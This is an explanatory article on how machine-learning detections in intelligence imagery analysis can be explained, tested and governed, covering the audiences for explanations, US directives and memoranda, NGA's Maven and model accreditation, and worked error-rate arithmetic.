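# Explaining Machine Judgments in Intelligence Analysis: What Analysts, Customers and Overseers Need to Know

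## What it means to explain a machine's judgment

In intelligence analysis, explainability is the degree to which someone can explain why a machine-learning model produced a particular output, or how the model behaves in general. Machine-learning models are programs that derive their rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Intelligence services use them to find objects in imagery, sort documents and intercepted messages, link records to identities, forecast conflict and score people for risk. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they get from input to output because the process is too complex or secret. The research field of explainable AI, or XAI, tries to explain such models, while lawmakers, courts and the services themselves argue over who owes an explanation to whom.

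A model might scan a new satellite image of a forest road, draw a box round a long vehicle and label it "missile launcher" with a score of 0.91. This is a detection, a claim that a given object, event or pattern is present in the data. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), a paper by a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), includes launchers among the objects that computer vision can track over time. The model assigns the score on a scale from 0 to 1, but only testing can show whether detections with a score of 0.91 are right 91 per cent of the time.

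### How a detection becomes a report

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?*, an introduction to the US agencies and their work, names five steps in producing intelligence: direction, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination. In the launcher case, direction means that an official wants to know whether another state is moving missiles out of garrison. A satellite collects the image. Processing turns the satellite's signal into a picture and, where a service has the software, runs the detection model over it. An imagery analyst then exploits the picture, which means extracting anything of intelligence value. Finally, the service disseminates the result to a customer, the official or commander who receives intelligence and acts on it.

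Analysts usually use the model for tip-offs. NGA's public page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes software that alerts analysts to objects and unusual activity so that they spend less time sifting. Pierson reports, however, that American analysts still do a great deal of scanning by hand, and argues that machine-first detection should become the default.

When a detection does arrive, the analyst can check it against earlier pictures of the same road, the dimensions of known launchers and information from other sources. In the traditional process described in the National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), the analyst then weighs the importance and accuracy of the material, connects it with earlier knowledge, writes a report that cites its sources, and revises and defends the text when editors challenge it. The report may use imagery alone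 or also draw on intercepts, human agents and public material. By the time the official reads that a launcher has probably left its garrison, the text may no longer include the box or the 0.91.

Maven, a Pentagon programme whose imagery work passed to NGA in 2023, feeds its detections into several other military platforms, so a commander may see a detection before any finished report exists. NGA also wants to turn more of its analysts' recorded observations into training labels for its models. An analyst who wrongly confirms a launcher could then pass the mistake on to the model's next version.

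### Four audiences and their questions

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued that asking whether a system is interpretable makes sense only if one also asks to whom. One of their scenarios closely resembles the launcher case. In an operation to kill or capture a target, military analysts operate a recognition system, a mission commander decides based on their reports, the target bears the consequences, and a tribunal may later examine the order. The same four roles recur across intelligence work: the analyst, the customer, the person affected, and the overseer, meaning a court, inspector, commissioner or legislative committee that checks an intelligence service.

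The analyst wants to know whether the model is right this time. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, an article by Gunning and Aha on a Pentagon research effort, describes analysts who receive recommendations from algorithms that often raise false alarms, and who must decide which to report as evidence and which to pursue further. To decide, it helps them to know which part of the image drove the score and in what conditions the model tends to fail. An analyst can measure the vehicle's outline if the score came from that, but has reason to doubt a score that came from the clearing around the vehicle. The danger for analysts is overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

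Customers ask how the intelligence service knows what it reports. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence lists the American customers as the president, the National Security Council, the heads of executive departments, senior military commanders and Congress. They need to know how much of the judgment rests on the model, whether anything independent supports it, and how sure the service is. Few of them can use a pixel-level explanation. Pierson finds only limited doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty, so there is no settled way to express a model's score of 0.91 in the prose of a report. What the customer needs also depends on the intended use. For general analysis it is often enough to know that an object is a tank, but for targeting, Pierson notes, the difference between a T-72 and a T-90 can have legal consequences and affect escalation.

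An overseer asks whether the method was lawful and sound, often long after the event. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an investigator therefore needs a system that has stored its past decisions and their explanations, or can regenerate the same explanations on demand. This is harder to provide if services follow Pierson's recommendation to retrain their models continuously as adversaries change their equipment. Unless a service archives every version, the model that flagged the launcher will no longer exist when an investigator examines the decision.

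Suppose, finally, that the vehicle was a timber lorry, and its owner learns that a foreign military treated it as a launcher. The owner will ask why, and an answer matters chiefly for contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it corrected. But Tomsett and colleagues observe that an enemy may want to know how the system works in order to avoid detection. An explanation detailed enough to clear the lorry could also teach a real launcher crew what to hide.

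These positions overlap. Congress is a customer and, through its committees, an overseer. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) derives a different list of four audiences from legal requirements. One of the four is the data scientists who build and repair models, for whom researchers first designed most explanation techniques. One person's needs also change over time. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when first learning to use it, and its reasoning about one patient when treating that patient. Similarly, an imagery analyst wants an overview of the system in the first week of training, and its reasoning about one image when looking at the forest road.

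### Why a network stays opaque when every number is visible

A modern launcher detector would normally be a deep neural network, which receives an image as a grid of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies its input *x* by a set of weights *W*, adds a set of constants *b* and applies a simple nonlinear function *f*, for example one that replaces every negative number with zero. The result, *f*(*Wx* + *b*), is the input to the next layer, and the last layer produces the 0.91. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs agree with the labels on a large stock of example images. Engineers choose the layout of the network, the algorithm and the examples, but as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

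Anyone with access to the file can print out a network's weights and repeat the arithmetic. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, explains why this is not enough to understand the network. The weights interact nonlinearly, so the effect of any one depends on many others and on the image. Networks also represent abstract properties that do not map neatly onto single weights, so the printout may contain no entry for "launch tube". Someone who repeats the arithmetic can confirm that the network outputs 0.91 but still cannot say what about the vehicle raised the score. Following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, Zednik treats a system as opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not then know the elements that matter for explaining it. A developer may know enough to repair the detector while the commander who relies on it knows nothing useful about it.

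It is unclear how far research can reduce this opacity. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) treats the black box as a limit on what experts can find out even after research, not just on what they know today. Specialists in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside networks, have made some progress. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) finds the strongest evidence in narrow, well-defined behaviours, such as how a language model picks the right name to complete a sentence that mentions two people. Barez and colleagues still see a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

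A model simple enough for a person to follow can still be a black box if it is kept secret. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026), a philosophical study of opaque methods in astronomy, cites COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its documentation suggests that a person could follow the model, but outsiders have no access to it. Security classification can have the same effect inside a government, where even the simplest rule for spotting launchers is a black box to an official without the necessary clearance.

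### Kinds of explanation, and things that resemble one

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes local explanations, which concern one output, from global explanations, which concern the whole model. A local explanation of the launcher detection might be an attribution, which assigns each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. An attribution drawn over the image as a heat map is called a saliency map. A local explanation might instead be counterfactual, giving the smallest change that would have altered the result, for example that the model would have labelled the vehicle a fuel truck if the chassis had been shorter. A global explanation would describe how the model generally behaves, for example that it relies heavily on vehicle length and performs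 badly in snow. An analyst examining one image mostly needs local explanations, while an overseer asking whether the method is sound mostly needs global ones.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post-hoc explanation is computed afterwards for a model that nobody can read directly. A readable model, which the literature calls "interpretable by design", lets a person follow its computation. A readable launcher detector might measure the vehicle's length, count its axles, award points for each and raise an alarm above a fixed total. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose case Doboszewski and Elder summarise, objects that a post-hoc explanation shows only one way the opaque model might work. She wants readable models wherever the stakes are high and holds that, with extra effort, they can usually match the accuracy of opaque ones. In imagery that effort is considerable,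 because someone has to decide in advance what the model should measure. Gunning and Aha took the more common view that the best-performing methods tend to be the hardest to explain.

An explanation can be convincing without being true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. A heat map that highlights the launch tube is plausible because a trained analyst would look there too, but it is unfaithful if the model responded to the tracks leading into the trees. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when someone acts on it. They argue that people can't detect the fault by inspecting the explanation, because anyone who understood the model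 well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation.

Better performance by the user also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text-sorting system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat a model's readability as a claim that needs testing. They doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies what it describes, and propose asking whether it is faithful enough for a given use.

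Phillips and colleagues add that the accuracy of an explanation is independent of the accuracy of the decision. The model may be right about the launcher even if the heat map is misleading. If the model is wrong, the heat map may still accurately show that it mistook a stack of logs for a launch tube, which is a very useful explanation for the analyst.

*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) proposes grading AI systems against the standards that American analysts must meet (ICD 203). It describes three common forms of documentation: datasheets on the training data, model cards on a model's type and assumptions, and factsheets on a system's purpose. Phillips and colleagues count such material as explanation of a system's "process". An overseer can use it to check whether the developers trained the detector on snow-covered forest, but it cannot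 explain to the analyst why this vehicle scored 0.91, because it predates the image.

An error rate measures how often a model is wrong, but not why, and it is easy to misread. Suppose a service runs its detector over 100,000 image tiles, of which 20 contain a launcher. The detector finds 19 of the 20 and raises a false alarm on one in a thousand of the rest, about 100 tiles. It has judged 99.9 per cent of the tiles correctly, yet only 19 of its 119 alarms are real, or roughly one in six. An analyst looking at an alarm needs the second figure. Both figures hold only for conditions like those of the test. Pierson warns that models trained on fixed datasets can quickly go out of date as adversaries modify their equipment and practise deception.

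The central dispute is whether such testing can justify relying on a model that nobody can explain. Some hold that it can if it shows the model is reliable, while others hold that the people who judge, act on or answer for a detection also need reasons for it.

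## What the official rules require

The main American rule on how analysts must justify their judgments is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). It was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets common policy for the US intelligence agencies. ICD 203 does not mention artificial intelligence (AI), but ODNI's later AI policy refers back to it. An analyst who puts a machine's detection into a finished report therefore has to meet the same standards as for any other evidence.

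### ICD 203 and the finished report

The directive lists nine standards of "analytic tradecraft". Under the standard on sources, analysts should identify the sources and methodologies behind a judgment and describe whatever affects their quality, such as age, completeness, possible deception and technical aspects of collection. In the launcher case, the detection model is part of the methodology. The analyst could meet this standard by writing that a model flagged the vehicle, that about one in six of the model's alarms was real in tests, and that the training images predate the other side's latest camouflage. The analyst could write this without knowing why the model gave this vehicle a score of 0.91.

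The standard on uncertainty is easier to break by accident. Analysts must express likelihood in fixed terms, each tied to a range of percentages: "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95. These percentages are probabilities that something is true, and a raw score may not be one. In the earlier example only 16 per cent of the alarms were real, which is "very unlikely" on the directive's scale. An analyst who knew nothing else about the vehicle and copied a score of 0.91 into prose could wrongly report that the alarm was "very likely" to be real.

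Analysts should also explain what causes their uncertainty. An explanation of the model would help here, for example by showing that the model had responded to tracks in the snow and hardly at all to the vehicle.

Analysts must also separate intelligence information from assumptions and judgments, and a model's detection does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It reaches the analyst as data, as the photograph does, but it is a conclusion about the photograph that no analyst drew. A careful report would attribute the label to the model. If the judgment depended on that label, the report should also state the assumption that the model works on snow-covered forest roads, and explain what would follow if it did not. ICD 203 calls for this treatment of any assumption on which an argument depends.

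ICD 203 comes closest to requiring an explanation in its standard on argument, under which relevant information and "coherent reasoning" should support every judgment. It does not settle whether a model's good test record counts as coherent reasoning. One could argue that it does, because if the model is right in nine out of ten cases like this one and has flagged this vehicle as a launcher, the vehicle is probably a launcher. People reason from a thermometer in the same way. One could also object that this argument contains nothing about this particular vehicle, so an editor who doubts the conclusion has nothing to examine. In practice, an analyst can often avoid the question by measuring the vehicle and comparing it with earlier pictures. The report then rests on the analyst's own reasons, and the model is used only to identify which vehicle to examine.

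Two further standards matter when analysts use models. Analysts should assess plausible alternatives, such as the timber lorry, and explain changes in their judgments. If a service retrains its detector and the next report counts twice as many launchers, the analyst should tell the customer whether more launchers arrived or the new version finds more of them.

ODNI enforces these standards mainly by regularly reviewing finished products, and an ombuds hears analysts' complaints about bias or poor tradecraft. The directive covers only "analytic products", so a detection that goes straight from a model to a commander's screen, as some of Maven's do, probably falls outside it. The scorecard that Blasch and colleagues proposed would partly fill this gap by applying the same nine standards to the tool itself. But a high score would describe the tool in general, not justify any one detection.

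### "To the extent practicable"

The agencies' first common guidance on AI, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, followed in 2020. It gives a good reason to want explanations: a model can reach the expected result by inappropriate criteria. It asks staff to choose methods that people can understand and explain, "to the extent practicable", so that users, overseers and, where appropriate, the public know how and why a system reached its outputs.

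The qualifier can be read in at least two ways. On a strict reading, an explainable method is impracticable only if nobody can build one that does the job, so a service able to build a readable launcher detector would have to use it. On a looser reading, the service could choose a neural network because it finds more launchers, costs less or is ready sooner. The framework does not define the term or name anyone to decide. It also states that it is a guide and "not a checklist", and that parts of it may not apply in every case.

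The wording on testing is much firmer. Every system "must be tested for accuracy" before deployment. So in 2020 the agencies already treated testing as a condition of use and explanation as something to provide where they could. The companion U.S. document, *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, promises customers and the public appropriate transparency only "within the bounds of security, technology, and releasability", so agencies can withhold an explanation on grounds of secrecy even when the technology could provide one.

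The framework also includes a question about how staff would respond if a customer asked, "How do you know this?" The follow-up questions cover the datasets and tools behind the output, how staff assessed its accuracy, and how they verified the results independently. For the launcher, a service could answer all of these from its records and a second source, without explaining what in the image raised the score.

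Ben Huebner, then ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer, set a higher standard when the agencies released the framework. In remarks quoted in C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020), Huebner ruled out ever telling a cabinet member that "that's kind of what the algorithm is telling us". According to Federal News Network, he also wanted customers to be able to "interpret and understand" AI results before acting on them. Taken literally, that would exclude many black-box models, but it could also mean only that a briefer must know how good the model is and what else supports the claim, which is roughly what the written questions require.

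One of those questions is whether the level of explainability conforms with ICD 203. This assumes that ICD 203 requires some explainability, though neither document specifies how much.

### ICD 505: a right to reject, without a right to reasons

Intelligence Community Directive 505 (ICD 505), published as ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), introduced binding rules on AI. It was signed on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. A later amendment removed the diversity office's role but kept the provisions discussed here.

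Under ICD 505, staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" its findings when appropriate. An analyst may therefore overrule the launcher detection, but the directive doesn't entitle them to any particular information for making that decision. An analyst who can see only a box and a score must either defer to the model or rely on their own reading of the image. A faithful account of what drove the score would give them a better basis for deciding.

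Agencies must tell recipients, for example through a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. This notice shows only that a model was involved, and agencies may omit it to protect operations, security, or sources and methods. A narrower ODNI rule from December 2024 standardised how agencies cite open-source and commercial information, including services that use AI, Federal News Network reported. These citations identify the service but do not explain how it reached its answer.

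The directive provides more for overseers. Agencies must be able to audit their AI systems for performance and compliance, and must do so periodically. They must track each model's origin and history, enter the model in a central registry once ODNI designates one, and keep inputs traceable to outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Where relevant, they must also design and deploy AI so that staff can meet ICD 203.

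ICD 505 does not use the word "explainability", but it covers the subject indirectly by requiring agencies' privacy and civil liberties safeguards to include adherence to guidance such as the 2020 framework. This gives the framework more force than it has on its own, but only for those safeguards, and the qualifier "to the extent practicable" still applies. Most of the directive does not apply to AI that anyone can use free of charge, provided that the agency has not modified it and uses it lawfully on the same terms as the public. The right to challenge and the duty to audit may therefore not apply when an analyst asks a free public chatbot about a photograph, though ICD 203 still governs any resulting report.

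### The 2026 memorandum

ICD 505 depends in several places on a presidential memorandum that is no longer in force, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). President Biden signed NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), in October 2024. It called for faster adoption of AI alongside protection for rights, privacy and safety. Its companion, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), prohibited some uses and set minimum risk practices for others. One prohibition, directly relevant to machine detections, barred agencies from distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning that made this clear to readers.

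On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", orders agencies to adopt AI faster, and requires the AI they adopt to have four properties:

- **Reliability** is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness** is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended ones.
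- **Steerability** is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives.
- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it when needed.

A black-box system can have all four qualities. The launcher detector would qualify if it found launchers at the required rate, still did so in snow, could be retrained to look for a new type, and had operators who watched its results and could switch it off. The memorandum defines eleven terms, but explainability, transparency and traceability are not among them.

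Much depends on the policies that the memorandum commissioned. Officials had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems, a classified annex and a new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. They had 120 days, until 3 October, to prepare a joint strategy on risk and standard methods for testing. It is unclear whether they met these deadlines, or whether any of the documents deals with explanation. The public may never see some of them, since the annex is classified and the White House reviews the testing methods before they are published "where appropriate". The governance policy should follow the rules for civilian agencies, but only "to the extent appropriate".

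The status of ICD 505 is also uncertain, though it probably remains in force. Its stated authority comes from statutes and a long-standing executive order, and NSPM-11 tells agencies to update their existing policies, which would make little sense if those policies had already lapsed. However, ICD 505 is presented in its own text as advancing the goals of NSM-25, so it could count as rescinded "associated guidance". ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the official list, includes ICD 505 under a notice that all policies are under review, but that version predates NSPM-11. Even if the directive stands, its provisions on impact assessment and risk management refer to documents that the president has withdrawn. ICD 203 and the 2020 framework are less likely to have been rescinded, because both are years older than NSM-25.

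Critics see the change as a loss of safeguards. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the earlier framework banned certain uses, singled out high-impact ones for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices, but that NSPM-11 offers no such framework and little guidance on protecting rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) likewise describes a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

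Others think that testing takes the place of the old safeguards. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. Under it, Nguyen says, the government brings testing in-house, writes it into contracts, monitors systems in use and cuts them off when they go wrong. Nguyen adds that such a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden policy than the White House admits, but doubts that people will trust this administration to carry out the new policy.

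The memorandum weakened the rules on explanation less than the dispute suggests. EPIC regrets the loss of bans, scrutiny and risk practices, none of which required anyone to explain an individual output. Losing the warning on analysis based solely on AI does matter, because ICD 505's notice has exceptions for secrecy and its future is in doubt. Testing cannot fully replace explanation, because an analyst cannot tell from an error rate whether the system judged a particular vehicle correctly. Monitoring outcomes works only if someone learns them, and an intelligence service may never find out whether the vehicle was a launcher.

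The memorandum may have more effect through procurement. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that agencies will turn the memorandum's policy pillars into contract terms. If they do, suppliers will have to prove that their systems are reliable and can be controlled, but will build explanation tools only if an agency asks for them separately.

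### Traceable is not the same as explainable

Military rules in the United States, NATO and the United Kingdom come closer to requiring explanation, although they often conflate it with traceability. A process is traceable if someone can reconstruct it afterwards. For the launcher, that would require a log of which image the service fed to which version of the model, what data the developers had trained it on, what threshold triggered the alarm and which analyst confirmed it. An investigator could follow every step and still not know whether the model had responded to the launch tube or to the clearing around it. Conversely, a heat map might correctly show the analyst that the score depended on the launch tube, but an investigator could not check this a year later if nobody had saved the image or the model version.

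| Principle | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, "Traceable" (February 2020) | Relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation | NSPM-11 neither repeals nor repeats it, but requires the department to bring its policies into line |
| NATO, "Explainability and Traceability" (October 2021) | AI applications are "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review of methods, sources and procedures | NATO kept its principles when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024 |
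| UK Ministry of Defence, "Understanding" (June 2022) | Relevant people appropriately understand both systems and their outputs, and designers provide the means for this | The ministry put its principles into practice through a directive, JSP 936, in November 2024 |

The Pentagon's principle is about understanding the technology and how it was developed, so good documentation and training could satisfy most of it. NATO's principle has "explainability" in its title, but the supporting text is mostly about review and verification. Only the British wording explicitly covers outputs as well as systems, so it comes closest to addressing the analyst's question about a single detection.

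The British policy is also the most explicit that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully. Under it, people should be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy those formally accountable. A commander could therefore accept an opaque launcher detector based on checks of its results. The word "appropriate", which appears in all three texts, leaves a similar decision to whoever is in charge. None of the three is a general rule for intelligence services, although the Pentagon's principle covers the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, which are part of the department. The British policy covers Defence Intelligence but not MI5, MI6 or GCHQ.

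### Whether any rule forbids an unexplained detection

None of these rules forbids an analyst to use a detection that nobody can explain, but the American ones restrict how the analyst may present it. A finished report that identified a launcher only because "the model flagged it" would breach ICD 203, because it would describe neither the quality of the method nor the uncertainty, and would hardly count as coherent reasoning. The report would probably comply if the analyst identified the model, gave its error rate in comparable conditions, considered whether the object was a timber lorry, and cited their own measurements. It might comply even without the measurements, if reviewers accepted a strong test record as reasoning.

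Fewer rules apply when there is no finished report. If the detection goes directly to a military platform, the rules on testing, control and accountability still apply. ICD 505 also requires notice to recipients, if that directive is still in force and secrecy does not prevent the notice. The lorry's owner cannot enforce NSPM-11, which expressly creates no rights against the government. A commander who must decide before an analyst has looked at the image may have only the score and the test record to go on.

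## Relying on detections that nobody can explain

Analysts and commanders at NGA, the US imagery agency, must decide every day whether a confidence score and a test record are enough to act on. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said that the agency receives millions of detections a day. Its main targeting programme is Maven, whose models find objects such as vehicles, people and buildings in satellite imagery, video and radar data. The models classify each object and attach a confidence score, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

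NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, told Congress in *National Security Space Programs* (2026) that Maven had more than 30,000 active users. Some military commands reported that it had cut the time needed to find an object by up to 80 per cent. Markham also said that automated tools, such as those that spot changes between images, now do about 30 per cent of basic analytic work, but he gave no figure for how often they are right.

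### Who checks the output

Many users see the detections through the Maven Smart System, a separate platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, a yellow box appears round a possible target in a live video feed, and the user can then compare available weapons, order a strike and watch the result on the same system. CSIS adds that human analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels.

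Gina Hurtado, who manages NGA's image-analysis programme ASPEN, said in USGIF's *Mission Focus* that organisations now generate far more detections than analysts can validate. Hurtado proposed having a second model check the first, so that people review only the higher-confidence results. This would reduce the workload, but a launcher half hidden under a net might score low, and then no analyst would see it. The second model would also add little if it made the same mistakes as the first, which is likely if both were trained on the same labelled images.

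Some products already go out with no human review. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reported in June 2025 that NGA had adopted a standard label for them, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label shows whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the product. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions. NGA would not release the label's full wording, so it is unclear whether it also gives the model's error rate.

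Whitworth thought that a person might still need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. The next director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, said in May 2026 that people would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). Bredenkamp did not say which decisions, and NGA was still finalising its framework for using AI.

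It is also unclear how thorough a check has to be. Whitworth said that Army leaders want units to choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour. A team of 20, the size of the targeting cell in one Maven exercise, would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. In that time, a person could look at the image again but could hardly measure the vehicle and find a second source.

### What accreditation covers

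NGA also checks the models themselves. In August 2024 it launched a pilot scheme called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). Accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures", according to NGA (2024). Whitworth said at a press roundtable that NGA would expect an accredited model behind any identification that used its formal levels of certainty (Defense Writers Group, 2024).

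By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one of them for Maven, and had set criteria for its model cards. A year later it opened a campaign for companies. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reported that the campaign would run until 21 July. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* described a 90-day process that could give successful firms an advantage in winning contracts.

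NGA's announcement does not require models to give reasons for individual detections. The scheme in effect assumes that sound development and testing justify using a model. Models bought from companies may be more opaque if the suppliers treat their designs and training data as trade secrets.

Public figures on accuracy are sparse and inconsistent. Tech Brew reports that in US military testing as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against about 84 per cent for human analysts. NGA says on its website that it has improved Maven's models to "meet or exceed" human performance. The two claims may refer to different dates or tasks. As with the detector that judged 99.9 per cent of tiles correctly, readers can learn little from a single accuracy figure about how many alarms are real.

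### What an error rate tells an analyst

Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 image tiles contain a launcher, and that the model finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other tiles. It would produce 90 true flags and about 500 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of its flags would be right. If it wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of the other tiles instead, it would produce about 50 false flags, and about 64 per cent of all its flags would be right.

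In general, let *p* be the share of tiles that contain a launcher, *s* the share of launchers that the model finds, and *f* the share of other tiles that it wrongly flags. The chance that a flag is right is then:

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Because launchers are rare, a small change in *f* makes a large difference to how often flags are right, and so does a change in *p*. If only 10 tiles contained a launcher, the better model's flags would be right about 15 per cent of the time instead of 64, with no change to the model. Analysts seldom know *p* in advance, since they are searching to find out how many launchers there are.

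An analyst can learn a good deal from these figures without any explanation of the model. At the higher false-alarm rate, the analyst would find 90 of the 100 launchers by opening the 590 flagged tiles instead of all 100,000. The other ten would be among the unflagged tiles, each of which has about a one in 10,000 chance of containing a launcher.

Analysts can also use these figures to work out how much further evidence a flag needs. The odds that a flag is right are 90 to 500. Suppose a service intercepts a radio signal that is ten times as likely when a launcher is present as when none is. The odds rise to 900 to 500, a probability of about 64 per cent. Cutting false alarms by nine-tenths would give the same improvement. This calculation works only if the signal is independent of whatever caused the model to flag the tile.

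The analyst cannot tell from these figures whether a particular flag is correct, because 15 per cent is an average over all 590 flags. Suppose that 400 of the false flags came from sawmills, where the model mistook stacked logs for launch tubes, and that no launcher was near a sawmill. A flag at a sawmill would then be almost worthless, while a flag anywhere else would have a 47 per cent chance of being right.

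Testers could discover this without looking inside the model if they sorted its results by location. But they can sort only by things that someone has thought to record. An explanation showing that the model responded to stacked cylinders could prompt them to check sawmills.

### The case for relying on test results

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Doctors have also adopted treatments because the theories behind them were convincing, and trials later showed that the treatments did not help. London concluded that regulators should require evidence that a system performs well and restrict its use to the tasks that the evidence covers.

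A more general version comes from Durán and Formanek, who wrote about computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Under their "computational reliabilism", a person can be justified in believing a result without being able to follow how the computer reached it, provided that the process usually gives correct results. They name four sources of evidence for this. Applied to the launcher detector, these would be:

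- **Verification and validation:** engineers check that the software works as intended and compare its detections with images whose contents they know.
- **Robustness analysis:** they check whether differently built models reach the same result.
- **Track record:** they look at where this and similar methods have succeeded or failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** imagery specialists judge whether the methods and results make sense.

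NGA's accreditation fits this approach fairly well, since it examines how developers built and tested a model. Agreement between two models counts for less if they share weaknesses, and Hurtado's proposal has the same problem.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold machines to a double standard. They pointed out that nobody can inspect the brain processes behind a person's decision either. People generally accept an explanation in terms of beliefs and aims, and Zerilli and colleagues thought it unfair to demand more detail from a machine.

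Whitworth has praised imagery analysts with more than 40 years' service for having "a certain intuitive approach". Such an analyst may recognise a launcher at a glance and struggle to explain how. If the service accepts this judgment because the analyst has usually been right, it would seem inconsistent to reject a model with an equally good record.

But this comparison doesn't remove the need for reasons. Zerilli and colleagues wanted machines to explain themselves as people do to one another. Their argument counts against demanding an account of every weight in a network, but it is still reasonable to ask which features of the vehicle mattered. Treating machines and people equally also requires comparable test results, and in the 2024 tests the human analysts did considerably better.

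### Where a test record falls short

Maven's performance shows how much an error rate depends on test conditions. Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder it. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* says US officials told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in deserts where weather quickly changes the landscape. If snow raised the example model's false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent, the chance that a flag was right would fall from 64 to 15 per cent, but the analyst might see the same box and score.

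London's answer would be to test the model in snow and not use it there until it passes. That is a good answer for conditions that testers can foresee.

It works less well against an opponent who deliberately changes the conditions. Whitworth warned in 2024 that clever adversaries would confound both training data and models, and trusted veteran analysts to notice. Unlike a tumour, which doesn't change because a hospital has bought a new scanner, a missile crew may well change its camouflage after learning that the other side uses automated detection.

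Suppose the opponent puts out 200 decoys, each in its own tile, and both models flag them all. The chance that a flag is right falls from 15 to 11 per cent for the weaker model, and from 64 to 26 per cent for the better one. Decoys therefore reduce the reliability of flags most when a model's false-alarm rate is low. Testers can add known decoys to their trials, but the opponent can design new ones afterwards. Knowing which features a model relies on would help testers predict which decoys might work.

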